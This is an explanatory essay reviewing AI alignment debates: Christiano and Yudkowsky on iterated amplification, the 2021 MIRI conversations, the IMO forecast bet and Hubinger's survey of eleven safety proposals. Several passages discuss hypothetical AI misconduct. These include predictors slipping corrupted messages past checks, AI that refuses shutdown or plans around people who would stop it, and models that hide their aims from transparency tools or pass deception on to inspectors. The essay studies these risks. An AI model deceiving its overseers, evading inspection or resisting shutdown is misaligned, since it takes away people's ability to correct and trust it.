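Yudkowsky's most concrete challenge involved Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks. It uses information about how the slope of the error changes, without writing out the full table of second derivatives. In his scenario, each worker begins the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening and then disappears. He asked how a group of them could invent this method, other than by blindly carrying out the steps of an AI program they did not understand. He chose the example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain the method well enough for an engineer to use it.

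A counterexample would be a task that one person can finish with enough time, but that no group of short-lived workers can finish safely. Yudkowsky offered a candidate without proving that it qualified. Christiano thought an experiment could settle the matter, but inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning in 2018, so the two would first have to find simpler tasks on which their predictions differed.

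In the comments, readers narrowed the disagreement to how short each person's piece of the work could be. One doubted that a group could safely split up a problem that needed a year's thought from a scientist of John von Neumann's ability. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could really not match one scientist working for a year. The reader conceded that they probably could, since a week is long enough to absorb earlier results and add to them, but argued that in ten-minute shifts no scientist would understand the work and they would all become "human transistors". Another reader was less sure about the week, because a scientist might spend all of it catching up.

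Christiano accepted one counterexample to a stronger version of his idea, which he credited to Wei Dai. A person may have a skill that works only when their whole brain receives the kind of input it learned from. They cannot use that skill on short messages, so the group would have to learn it from scratch. Christiano did not think this harmed the plan, because he had never expected amplification to supply knowledge of the world without new data. He cared whether the group could learn to use such data well.

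Christiano also predicted that people could probably learn to break up tasks like designing Hessian-free optimization, and that good demonstrations might arrive within one or two years. When someone asked two years later whether they had, he replied, "I think not." He said progress on easier questions had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped, and that most of what he had learned from the delay was about people, institutions and the difficulty of getting things done. He invited readers to check again a year later, but nobody in the thread did.

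The missed forecast is evidence against his optimism, but only weak evidence that Yudkowsky was right about the limits of short-lived workers. A research programme can run late because its experiments are hard to organise, even if the idea is workable.

### How exact do the copies need to be?

No real training process makes a perfect copy, and small errors can grow from one round to the next. In the addition example, suppose that training makes each new model fail on an extra 1% of sums, and that one wrong answer makes the group's total wrong. A₁ fails 1% of the time. A₂ learns from a group containing five copies of A₁ and fails about 6% of the time. A group with 17 copies of A₂ gets the right total about 36% of the time. H could ask extra copies to check the sums, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

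Christiano expected his imperfect imitations to "mess up all over the place", but he hoped to arrange things so that their errors would make the system less competent but not malicious. Yudkowsky was more worried about errors that do not look like errors. His example was a program that solves a Rubik's cube but also uses the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. It is much harder to test that the program does nothing else than to test that it solves the cube.

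An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would do only what that person would do. But Yudkowsky thought exact imitation was harder than superior performance. For instance, an AI that plays Go exactly like a particular master is harder to build than one that beats him. An AI that could imitate a person exactly would therefore be dangerous before the plan had made anything safe. A rougher imitation might be easier to build, but if it only had to fool people in conversation, it could hide anything they fail to notice.

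Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was not relying on it. He wanted a smarter overseer to look inside the weaker model for undesirable side effects, and methods for finding situations in which the model might behave badly. Christiano wrote that he would be largely convinced he was "doomed" if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible. The Rubik's cube program illustrates what an overseer would have to catch, but it does not show that catching it is impossible.

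Yudkowsky quantified only one part of this problem. He recalled Christiano's earlier suggestion to train a million predictors and discard those that failed to predict what people really do. Suppose a dishonest predictor assigns a millionth of its probability to corrupted messages. It must give the true messages slightly less probability than an honest predictor does, so each observation of a real person multiplies its odds relative to the honest one by about 0.999999. After a million observations, its odds are still 37% of what they were. Reducing them a thousandfold takes about seven million observations.

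Yudkowsky doubled the figure to 14 million observations, because a few of the million predictors could build up a lead through lucky bets. Each observation requires a person to think for a day, so the total is about 38,000 years of human thought. He also suspected that every bad predictor might need its own 14 million observations.

Christiano guessed that a fixed number of observations per bad predictor would be enough, but he did not show how. Yudkowsky added in an edit that he might see a more efficient method too. The calculation was the objection readers could check most easily, but by then it mattered little because Christiano had mostly abandoned that part of the plan. He had become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors, which he had only ever offered as one possible approach.

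### Where the 2018 exchange stopped

Near the end of his post, Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before the plan interested him in practice. Engineers would need to be able to build the imitations before someone else's AI ended the world. The imitations would have to stay as good as the people they copied after several rounds. Groups of them would have to be capable enough to make a decisive difference while still acting on their members' good intentions. The engineers would also need a reason to trust the powerful AI doing the imitating.

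Yudkowsky was willing to accept a system that ran about 20 times slower than its rivals. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly fatal.

Christiano called the objections legitimate difficulties and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, but not with his account of Christiano's current views. He argued that other approaches, including MIRI's theoretical research, would run into most of the same problems. Yudkowsky still thought the plan could not work unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence. He also recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use. They did not resolve their main disagreement, and they debated again in 2021.

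Another reader, Alex Zhu, tried to state the plan clearly in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*. Christiano asked for corrections to "serious errors" in earlier drafts, then endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views. In the comments, Yudkowsky argued that training leaves "weird squiggles" in a model, meaning odd behaviour on inputs that look normal. Christiano replied that he did not really know what Yudkowsky meant by the term.

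Christiano then put rough numbers on part of the disagreement. He saw more than a one-in-three chance that alignment methods could keep up with more capable AI without much extra work, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance below 10%. But he said changing his mind on this would not bring him close to MIRI's overall position. One reader thought most of the progress so far had come from Christiano rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations of his plan.

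Critics could also earn money. *Prize for probable problems* records $5,000 for Wei Dai's points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces, and $3,000 for an argument by the user eric_langlois about making the amplified system secure. Paying for objections gives competent readers a reason to look for them, but it does not oblige the author to abandon the plan when they find some.

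### What Byrnes kept and what he gave up

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns the way a human brain does, came back to the plan in March 2026. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, he tries to separate Christiano's goal from his method, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Byrnes has always doubted that IDA would work well, and refers readers to earlier criticism by Yudkowsky and Wentworth. He expects systems built this way to be too weak to matter much, either as a danger or as a solution.

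Byrnes keeps the idea of an *approval-directed agent*. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a person, Hugh, rates the actions of an AI, Arthur. An AI that aims only for a high rating has a reason to deceive or brainwash Hugh. Following a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski, Byrnes describes an AI that instead judges each plan by what Hugh would think of it now. Hugh would disapprove of being brainwashed, so the AI rejects any plan to brainwash him, even though he would give it the highest rating afterward.

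Byrnes thinks people sometimes work this way. A man who admires an honest friend wants the friend's approval, but he may feel ashamed even to consider lying to get it. If some brains can be motivated like this, an AI that works on similar principles might be too.

Byrnes repeats two problems that Demski raised. No person can check the billions of plans that a powerful AI might consider, so the AI needs a learned substitute for Hugh, which may differ from the real Hugh. Hugh may also lack the knowledge to judge a plan, for instance one that depends on physics nobody has explained to him. Byrnes does not claim to have solved either problem, and he answers "I don't know!" when he asks whether the analogy leads to safe AI.

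One commenter asked what would correct an imagined admirer whose approval had drifted from what is good. Byrnes replied that the post "contains no plan" and that he studied human motives to understand how they work, not to copy them directly into an AI, but he proposed no correction mechanism. He described his post fairly, but anyone who wants to turn the idea into a plan still faces the objection.

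Another commenter challenged Byrnes's claim that the original method would be too weak. The commenter argued that GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model, had probably solved an open mathematics problem, so Yudkowsky's argument about capability might rule out things that language models can already do. The result is evidence against very low limits on what language models can do. It does not show that a person and many weak helpers could have solved the problem by dividing it up, or that the resulting system would have been safe.

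Byrnes defends his view of those limits in the comments under a companion post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He imagines training a language model on text with no linear algebra, then giving it linear algebra textbooks, and predicts that it could not build on their ideas. A person's brain changes over several weeks of studying the books, but the model's parameters stay fixed. For every new word or part of a word, the model has to make sense of the books again with the same limited number of processing steps.

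A critic answered that the model could write notes to itself, so that later steps could build on earlier ones. Byrnes replied that the notes would just be more pages of a textbook the model could not understand. The critic still thought this kind of learning was plausible in future models, though a bit less so than before the exchange.

This is close to Yudkowsky's puzzle about workers who live for a day, except that here each worker lasts for one step of a language model. Byrnes makes the same exception for a model that carries out a program without understanding it. Byrnes's version is easier to test, because researchers could remove linear algebra from a model's training data and see what happens, though he says nobody has done so.

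### Why it is hard to refute an informal plan

An author can change an informal plan without anyone being able to say exactly when it became a different plan. When Lorell replaced the measure of error in the resampling theorem, readers could see that he had proved a new theorem, but Christiano could move from large collections of predictors to closer inspection of a model's workings and still call the plan iterated amplification. That change may well have been an improvement, but the critic then has to start again, and nobody can tell whether the new part works with the old ones until the author writes down a complete version.

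Critics of informal plans also rely on guesses about systems that nobody has built. Yudkowsky doubted that workers of below-average intelligence who each had one day to work would ever invent the wheel. He also argued that training an AI for one purpose might produce an AI with a different goal, just as evolution selected people for spreading their genes without giving them that as an explicit goal. Christiano answered that evolution involved no attempt to prevent this, and that training a helpful AI was more like breeding an animal to be docile. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither gives a reader much idea of how likely the plan is to fail.

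Exchanges like this can still help readers understand a plan, even if they don't improve it. Christiano named two methods and said his plan would largely fail if they were impossible, and Yudkowsky named the conditions that would change his mind. A vague doubt about dividing up thought became a disagreement about weeks and minutes. One reader called the post perhaps the first real conversation about Christiano's work they had seen between people who deeply disagreed. Another said that Christiano's replies had helped them understand his ideas.

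Evidence could test some of these assumptions. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said he might change his mind after seeing whether AIs become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight. But somebody has to collect the evidence and bring it back to the argument. That happened with Christiano's forecast in the 2018 thread, because he had given a date and a reader came back to ask about it.

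## What did the 2021 MIRI conversations settle?

Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in September 2021, this time in a chat room with other researchers present. MIRI published the logs of this debate and several related ones as the *2021 MIRI conversations*. The conversations settled none of the large disagreements, but they led several participants to correct their accounts of each other's views and produced one forecast that could be checked against a later event.

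### How the conversations worked

The chats ran on Discord from 5 September to late November 2021, according to the dates in MIRI's index. Yudkowsky took part in nearly all of them. According to the EA Forum's page for the series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the people he argued with included Christiano, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah (by then at DeepMind), and Richard Ngo (who had recently moved to OpenAI).

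Nate Soares moderated the opening debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky. He kept time, called a break after about 90 minutes and occasionally suggested what the crux might be. Between sessions Ngo wrote a summary in a shared document, and others commented on it. Rob Bensinger posted the logs after light editing, according to his LessWrong page *2021 MIRI Conversations*. He fixed typos and a handful of confusing sentences, moved some messages for clarity and removed the names of people who did not want to be cited.

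The last logs came out on 28 February 2022. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) invited readers to an open thread on LessWrong two days later, where they could ask Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Ngo and Shah questions.

In 2018 Christiano inserted his replies into a finished text, while in the 2021 chats either person could ask what the other meant before attacking it. The chat format had its own problems. Yudkowsky wrote in a preface that he had arrived with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck and had tried to address those, so some of his early answers look evasive.

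### Can an AI be useful enough without dangerous planning?

In the first log, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what an early developer could safely do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky expected that only a few developers would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people would have code that could destroy the world if somebody turned up its power. He thought one of the early developers would therefore have to perform a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to prevent this. His stand-in example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI. He meant it to show how much power he thought a pivotal act would take, not as a proposal.

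He argued that an AI with that much power has to search through possible courses of events and pick the ones that lead to a given result, which he called *consequentialism*. He considered this dangerous by default because a strong search for almost any result will also find ways around the people who might interfere.

Ngo objected that an AI could understand the world much better than people do and still be worse at pursuing goals in it. Human brains evolved to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science. An AI trained mainly to answer questions would be under little pressure to develop long-term memory or ambition. If such an AI could do alignment research, that research might serve as the pivotal act.

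Yudkowsky thought solving hard intellectual problems and taking over the world had more in common than Ngo realised. He compared building an AI that could do the first but not the second to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Such a system may never have driven a blue car, but the skills are so similar that it is very close to being able to.

They agreed more about mathematics than this suggests. Yudkowsky said his view did not rule out a superhuman theorem-prover without dangerous goals. If there were a theorem whose machine-checkable proof would save the world, he would immediately make that the research priority. He didn't know of one, and he thought alignment research was quite different. An alignment researcher has to form hypotheses about the real world, design experiments and explain the results to people who cannot check them mechanically.

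Ngo replied that these abilities come in degrees. An AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might lose track of what it was doing over a month. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI's attention span was a sensible precaution, but he recalled that a language model, Transformer-XL, had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then worked on passages of about 4,000. This tenfold extension did not surprise Ngo. A hundredfold one would have surprised him a little, but not Yudkowsky.

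In the next session Ngo suggested an AI that writes plans for people to read but does not carry them out, which is close to the tool that Karnofsky defended in 2012. Yudkowsky answered that the danger is in the plan, so people who cannot understand a design for nanomachines are no safer if they carry it out themselves. Ngo then narrowed the suggestion to a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky conceded that this might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but pointed out that anyone could feed it a description of the actual world.

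Ngo also wanted a reason to believe that "consequentialism" was a precise enough idea to predict how real AIs would behave. Yudkowsky said he did not know how to teach the idea. He said people seemed to need exercises, as a child may need to count apples and coins before seeing that the order of addition never matters, but he had not worked out which exercises to set. Ngo asked instead for successful advance predictions. In a public comment reproduced in the last log, he said that without them he was in the same position as someone told by George Soros that an event confirmed Soros's theory of reflexivity. Yudkowsky answered that the idea was more like probability theory than Newton's theory of gravity, so it should be judged by whether the abstraction fitted the case at hand and not by successful predictions.

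Yudkowsky may be right that some true ideas are hard to convey, but a reader who has not grasped such an idea cannot tell it from a mistake. An objection that depends on one therefore fails at the third step of the feedback loop, where others have to be able to check it.

### Gradual or sudden progress?

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AGI would arrive. In MIRI's summary, Christiano thought that systems like GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained essentially the technology needed for AGI. He expected developers to scale it up over the coming decades, and its effects to grow gradually and fairly predictably. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI. He expected that when somebody found out, it would probably come as a surprise and progress very quickly to abilities that could save or destroy the world.

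In several logs, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for an event to which their views gave clearly different probabilities. Yudkowsky named three that he thought were more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own: the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, a $10 trillion training run, and ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year.

Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on one model before humanity had already faced the alignment problem. He was willing to bet on economic growth, but it was hard to write terms that would let Yudkowsky collect, because until about 2045 Yudkowsky could hardly win unless the world was about to end, and then the money would be of little use to him. Christiano also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that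 would be settled in time.

### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one usable disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems over two days. In November 2021 Yudkowsky put at least 16% on AI being technically able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano's snap judgement was that 2025 was out of reach. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, he put 8% on AI winning gold and 4% on it solving the hardest problem.

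Christiano (2022) published these numbers that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The forecast covered the contests from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest it attempted and work within the contestants' time limits, and a silver or bronze medal would not count. The bet was for credibility rather than money.

Christiano filled in the details in 2025, before that year's contest, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but only complete solutions would count. It would have four and a half hours for each day's problems. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred separate attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also noticed that he and Yudkowsky had set slightly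 different deadlines. Yudkowsky had once said "end of 2025", which would have allowed an attempt months after the contest. Christiano would have given that version a 10% chance.

The difference did not matter in the end. OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had scored 35 points out of 42, working under contest time limits without tools or internet access. The model solved the first five problems, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Two days later, Google DeepMind reported the same score on the same five problems (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The IMO certified Google's result, but OpenAI had not entered the contest (Axios, 2025, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*). The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome, according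 to a comment under his post. Neither system solved problem 6, the hardest under his definition, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen.

### How far should the result move a neutral reader?

Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. This is the one "bit" of credit Christiano had promised him. A reader who began with equal trust in the two forecasters would end with odds of 2 to 1, or 67% for Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved toward Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

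That calculation assumes each number reflects the forecaster's whole view of AI. A commenter under Christiano's post thought a factor of about 1.05 was more reasonable, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about doubling into a footnote.

One way to allow for this is to treat each number as a mix of the forecaster's general view and the 12% that either of them might have guessed after a few hours' thought.

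| Weight on the general view | Gold if Yudkowsky's view is better | Gold if Christiano's view is better | Reader's trust in Yudkowsky, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 8% | 67% |
| 50% | 14% | 10% | 58% |
| 25% | 13% | 11% | 54% |

Something near the bottom row seems right. Christiano said in 2025 that he had probably overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, and that Yudkowsky had picked out the claim he most disagreed with. He also said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so his error went beyond misreading old exam papers. Yudkowsky had not exactly foreseen the result either, since he had only given it at least a 16% chance. A commenter who guessed 30% in 2022 did better than both.

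It is less clear whether the medal supports gradual or sudden progress. Christiano had written beforehand that a gold would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, but he was mainly worried that a traditional theorem-proving program would narrowly win gold in an easy year. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports OpenAI's claim that its winning model was general-purpose. That looks rather like Christiano's picture of existing technology steadily improving, although general-purpose methods can also be new.

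The medal was also a noisy measure of ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved. If one more of the six problems had been hard, the same models might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have won.

The result provides almost no evidence about how difficult alignment is. The contest tested what an AI could do, and the alignment dispute is about what a much more powerful AI would try to do. Ngo expected AI to become very good at proving theorems without acquiring goals in the wider world, and Yudkowsky had said that his own view allowed for this. A harmless AI that could win a gold medal was therefore compatible with both positions. Christiano had warned in 2022 that the forecast did not bear much on "deep facts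 about intelligence".

### Why might alignment generalise less well than ability?

In the last log, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed a more central part of the alignment dispute. Shah agreed that plans with very large effects need consequentialist reasoning, but he thought there was a fair chance that developers could aim that reasoning at good ends without much special effort.

He described an AI that learns from people's judgements in situations too mild for it to do serious damage, such as answering emails. Later, somebody asks it for something far more powerful. Shah wasn't confident either way about whether this would be safe. Yudkowsky was confident it would be unsafe, because nothing in the mild situations resembles the powerful ones. Shah used the car example against him, arguing that by the same reasoning a robot trained only on blue cars should be bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky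 agreed that abilities can carry over to new situations, as human abilities carried over from the savannah to space. He expected the AI's planning skill to carry over but its corrigibility to fail.

In the first debate, Soares compared this to hitting a small, distant target with a laser. The plan has to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it around mirrors. People who switch the AI off are like the fog, and people who change its goal are like the mirrors. The designers want a plan that overcomes every disturbance except being switched off or having its goal changed, which is an odd requirement for a plan.

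Yudkowsky also cited failed attempts by MIRI researchers and workshop guests to write down a set of preferences for an AI that would let people shut it down without trying to make them do so. Soares said they had hoped to show that corrigibility only seemed to conflict with effective planning, and had failed. Harms's later formula, which rewarded ruin, failed at a similar task. These failures are some evidence that the task is hard, but few people have worked on it, and they were looking for a mathematical description. A trained model might behave corrigibly even if nobody has such a description.

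Shah offered cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a possible counterexample. In CIRL, the AI does not know the right goal and treats people's behaviour as evidence about it. While it is unsure, it asks questions and avoids irreversible actions, which is compatible with effective planning. Yudkowsky replied that the AI listens only until it thinks it has learned enough. If its method of interpreting behaviour is slightly wrong, it will settle on the wrong goal and then refuse to be switched off. Shah agreed that CIRL would not help people survive that kind of mistake. He still thought it showed that an effective planner could, in principle, try to learn what people want.

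Soares then argued that the asymmetry should be expected in ordinary training, because every problem an AI solves rewards general problem-solving and so constantly reinforces it, while the problems do not contain human values in the same way. Shah answered that internet text contains a lot of human values, and that training on human feedback is also fairly close to them. This point seems the easiest in the log to investigate with language models, since researchers can compare how a model's abilities and its trained restraints hold up in unfamiliar situations. A good result at today's level of ability would still not show what happens at the level Yudkowsky had in mind.

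Near the end, Shah asked whether Soares, if he were made much more intelligent, could write a plan to help an alien civilisation while accepting its corrections. Soares said he would be capable of it but not motivated. Shah concluded that the danger must then come from bad motives rather than from planning itself. Soares agreed that a powerful planner that produced only corrigible plans would solve most of the problem, but said that getting one was the hard part.

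### Don't steal, or don't get caught?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, returned to the question of motives in a follow-up chat with Yudkowsky. They discussed children who are punished for stealing. Most of them learn a real aversion to theft, but a few learn only to avoid getting caught. Alexander asked why AIs would not learn the real aversion too.

Yudkowsky answered that evolution had prepared children to learn sympathy. He compared this to an animal growing a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth but does not contain the instructions for it, and a different species might not respond at all. He estimated that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, of which perhaps 7.5 megabytes describe the brain's wiring. In his view, evolution had fit a tendency toward sympathy into that small space under particular ancestral conditions that AI training would not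 reproduce.

Alexander proposed another explanation. A five-year-old is too clumsy to steal a cookie unnoticed, so "never steal" works better than "don't get caught". The child settles on the simpler rule and never revisits it. Yudkowsky replied that the Soviet Union had tried to shape people through upbringing alone and failed, and that experimental psychology had found many inborn tendencies. Those are reasons to doubt that upbringing alone explains human morality, but they do not rule out that an AI trained while it was too weak to cheat would form a similar habit.

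Alexander then asked whether an AI with the same structure as a brain and the same experiences would turn out the same. He had expected the answer to be yes, almost by definition. When Yudkowsky said no, Alexander reread the exchange and realized he had mistakenly been treating evolution and childhood as one process. In people, they are two kinds of learning that happen at different times, while in an AI a single training process takes the place of both. He said he would have to go back over all his thoughts on the subject, and changed the topic.

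### What changed, and what stayed open

The most definite changes were to the summaries. Shah, whose summary of the 2018 exchange had misled one reader, emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft of his new summary before publishing it in his newsletter. Ngo's summary had already gone through several rounds of comments.

| Draft wording | What the person described said about it |
|---|---|
| Ngo: alignment techniques "will not be good enough" | Yudkowsky asked for a statement about the current trajectory, not a prediction of certain failure |
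| Shah: this is Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky said it was his answer to Ngo's questions, and other people would have got other answers |
| Shah: Yudkowsky finds safe AI help with alignment research plausible but unlikely | Yudkowsky said it was "just not plausible" |
| Shah: in Ngo's view, narrow AI cannot destroy the world, because people decide which plans to carry out | Ngo disagreed, since plenty of people would be willing to use it destructively |

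These differences are large for a reader who knows the debate only through a summary. They came from two careful people who had the full text in front of them, which suggests that readers often misunderstand arguments that nobody checks with the author.

The participants also made substantive concessions. Ngo withdrew an early claim that rule-following is a natural way for minds to work, calling it far too general. Shah had believed that MIRI and Christiano meant different things by "corrigibility", but he later decided that they meant roughly the same thing and might want it for different reasons. He thought MIRI might want corrigibility as a way to survive mistakes, and others as a way to help an AI learn what people value. He said this distinction was new to him. Soares was still not confident that Shah's description matched his own concept of corrigibility.

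The conversations also ruled out one likely crux, which was whether a safe AI could help with alignment research in any concrete way. Yudkowsky challenged Shah to say how it could, expecting an abstract answer. Shah gave three examples: an AI that labels the parts of a neural network in words or pictures, one that rewrites a network as readable code, and one that searches for inputs that make another AI misbehave. Yudkowsky did not call these impossible or unsafe. He had expected researchers to try such things, and thought they would only give people better evidence that an AI was planning to kill them, without a way to fix it. So the two could agree on what the tools might do and still disagree about whether they would be enough.

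Shah named the difficulty of alignment as the remaining crux. Soares was reluctant to accept this, which was reasonable because it nearly restates the disagreement. He asked Shah to describe, in terms that MIRI would accept, which problems remained once an AI's designers had told it to work out what people really want. Shah's list, which Soares called "passable", began with getting the AI to care about that goal at all.

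During the open discussion, Bensinger compiled the important questions on which people in the field still disagreed. The blog post *What is AI alignment about?* (2022) reproduces his list of 16 questions under five headings. The first is how hard alignment is. Others include whether AGI will be a scaled-up version of systems like GPT-3 and how continuous progress will be. All three were still in dispute after nearly six months of chats and comments.

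### Was it worth the length?

LessWrong counts 198,846 words in the series, according to a comment in the closing thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. That is about 13 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The same commenter asked whether anyone would pay for a good summary. The person who wrote MIRI's index called its summaries "extremely cursory" and had no plans to write better ones, but hoped other people would respond to parts of the debate in depth.

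A reader's notes on Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* are harsher. The writer found one log frustrating because the participants spent too long on how to argue and too little on AI. Ngo seldom stated his own opinion there, so the writer found it hard to see why he asked his questions. Ngo later set out his reasons for optimism in a separate document, but the writer finished it unsure what his argument was. The writer praised Soares's moderation and wished he had intervened more.

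These complaints are fair. Readers of a chat log have to work out which remarks mattered, and an objection is of little use to a proposal's critics if it takes them a day and a half to find. More moderation would probably have helped, as would a short opening statement from each side, which Yudkowsky suggested in his preface.

The logs made public some things that a polished essay would have hidden. Commenters in the closing thread were grateful to see discussions that normally happen in private. Readers can see where Ngo correctly guessed Yudkowsky's next answer, where Alexander noticed his confusion, and how a summary changed when the person being summarized objected. At least one piece of new work also followed. Steven Byrnes wrote *Consequentialism & Corrigibility*, which sketches a proposal, partly in response to the first debate, and he used the closing thread to ask for arguments that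 his approach was doomed. The first reply shown there came from a reader who was less sure what "corrigibility" meant after reading some of the newer logs.

The participants doubted that more debate of the same kind would help. Ngo thought it would keep running into different attitudes toward abstract theories. He suggested that someone should instead learn Yudkowsky's view well enough to rederive his conclusions and explain them in a new way. Christiano attributed much of the difficulty to style, though he also thought Yudkowsky was overselling his way of thinking about the future. Shah objected when a commenter implied that other researchers left it to Yudkowsky to find the flaws in their proposals. He said he tried to break his own proposals, disagreed with Yudkowsky's diagnoses, and usually did not ask for them because he did not expect them to be useful.

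## What do surveys and agenda-wide critiques add?

The critics described so far mostly criticized one proposal at a time. A survey applies the same questions to many proposals, so it can reveal a weakness that several of them share. An agenda-wide critique covers one researcher's whole programme and compares the theorems with the claims they are supposed to support. Nate Soares, who moderated the opening debate of the 2021 conversations, has written one of each. Both discuss John Wentworth's research, so readers can compare how the same critic uses the two methods.

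### Four questions for eleven proposals

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, examined eleven ways to build advanced AI with machine learning. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, asked four questions about each:

1. *Outer alignment.* If a model really pursued its training objective, would people like the result?
2. *Inner alignment.* How can developers ensure that training produces a model that pursues this objective?
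3. *Training competitiveness.* Could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford the method without losing that lead?
4. *Performance competitiveness.* Could the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI to do?

The camera proposal fails on outer alignment because an AI that tampers with the cameras is doing what its training rewards. Hubinger thought earlier work had concentrated on such failures and neglected inner alignment. He included the last two questions because a plan to do nothing would be quite safe but not help.

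Three of the proposals show how this works. In a variant of Christiano's iterated amplification, a person periodically inspects the model with help from an earlier version of it. In *microscope AI*, people train a model to make predictions, then study its insides to find out what it has learned, and never let it act. In *STEM AI*, a model is trained only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never learns to model people.

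| Question | Amplification with inspection | Microscope AI | STEM AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Depends on the people it imitates | Probably fails in the limit of perfect prediction | Probably fails in the limit |
| Inner alignment | Depends on catching deception early | Depends on telling prediction from planning | Unclear, since limiting its subject matter is not enough |
| Training competitiveness | Likely for reasoning, unlikely for fine motor control | Likely for training the model, uncertain for extracting its knowledge | Depends on how hard these subjects are for AI |
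| Performance competitiveness | Depends on whether people can divide up hard tasks | Perhaps enough for a few important decisions | Possibly huge benefits, but no help with alignment |

Most of these verdicts are conditional. They are useful for deciding what to research next, but few are grounds for withdrawing a proposal. The most pointed is Hubinger's observation that STEM AI is the only approach on the list that cannot do alignment research, because its safety comes from never thinking about people. It might therefore produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without making that AI safer.

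The common questions work best for comparing proposals that differ in one part. In imitative amplification, a model learns to copy a person who can consult the model. With unlimited training, the result would match an enormous tree of people consulting each other, and Hubinger hoped designers could make this safe by controlling what those people do. Approval-based amplification instead trains the model to win the person's approval. The tree then contains models trained for approval, and he thought it would be hard to guarantee anything about their behaviour. But the change might also make the system more useful, since people can often recognise good ideas they would not have had themselves.

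The survey also shows that all eleven proposals need a way to catch or prevent a model that hides its aims. Six rely on transparency tools, which show people some of what happens inside a model. The other five use *relaxed adversarial training*, in which an overseer estimates the chance that the model will do something catastrophic and training pushes that estimate down. Hubinger doubted that an inspection after training would catch a model that was trying to fool the tools. Training on the overseer's estimate might stop deception before it starts, or it might teach the model to pass the check. If nobody can build an overseer that recognises deception, all eleven proposals are at risk of failing. Someone who had read only one of them might mistake this shared problem for a flaw in that proposal's design.

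Hubinger took some care over accuracy. He thanked Christiano, Rohin Shah and eight others for feedback, and he warned that his descriptions were his own versions, which the proposals' creators might not endorse. The warning protects the creators from unfair blame, but it also lets them answer any objection by saying their version is different.

### What readers did with the survey

A commenter on the forum version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* found a problem with amplification and periodic inspection. Suppose a model realises that its goals differ from its human overseer's and decides to hide this. If the overseer asks the previous version of the model to examine it, that version may come to the same realisation during the examination and make the same decision, so the deception spreads to the inspector.

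Hubinger agreed that this was a problem. He thought it could be quite difficult for the inspector to recognise a model that was not yet deceptive but would become so once it understood its situation. He suggested checking that the model is *myopic*, meaning it judges each answer by a fixed standard and not by the answer's consequences. Such a model should never conclude that deception is worthwhile. He did not show that anyone could carry out this check.

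Another commenter graded all eleven proposals on how powerful the resulting AI would be and how much they would trust it. They trusted *narrow reward modelling*, which uses human feedback to train an AI for one limited task, more than most of the others. When someone asked why, the commenter said that amplification was specific enough to discuss with current technology, while narrow reward modelling required advances not yet made, which gave them "wiggle room to be hopeful". Any ranking can make a vague proposal look better than a detailed one because the vague proposal has fewer definite parts to criticise.

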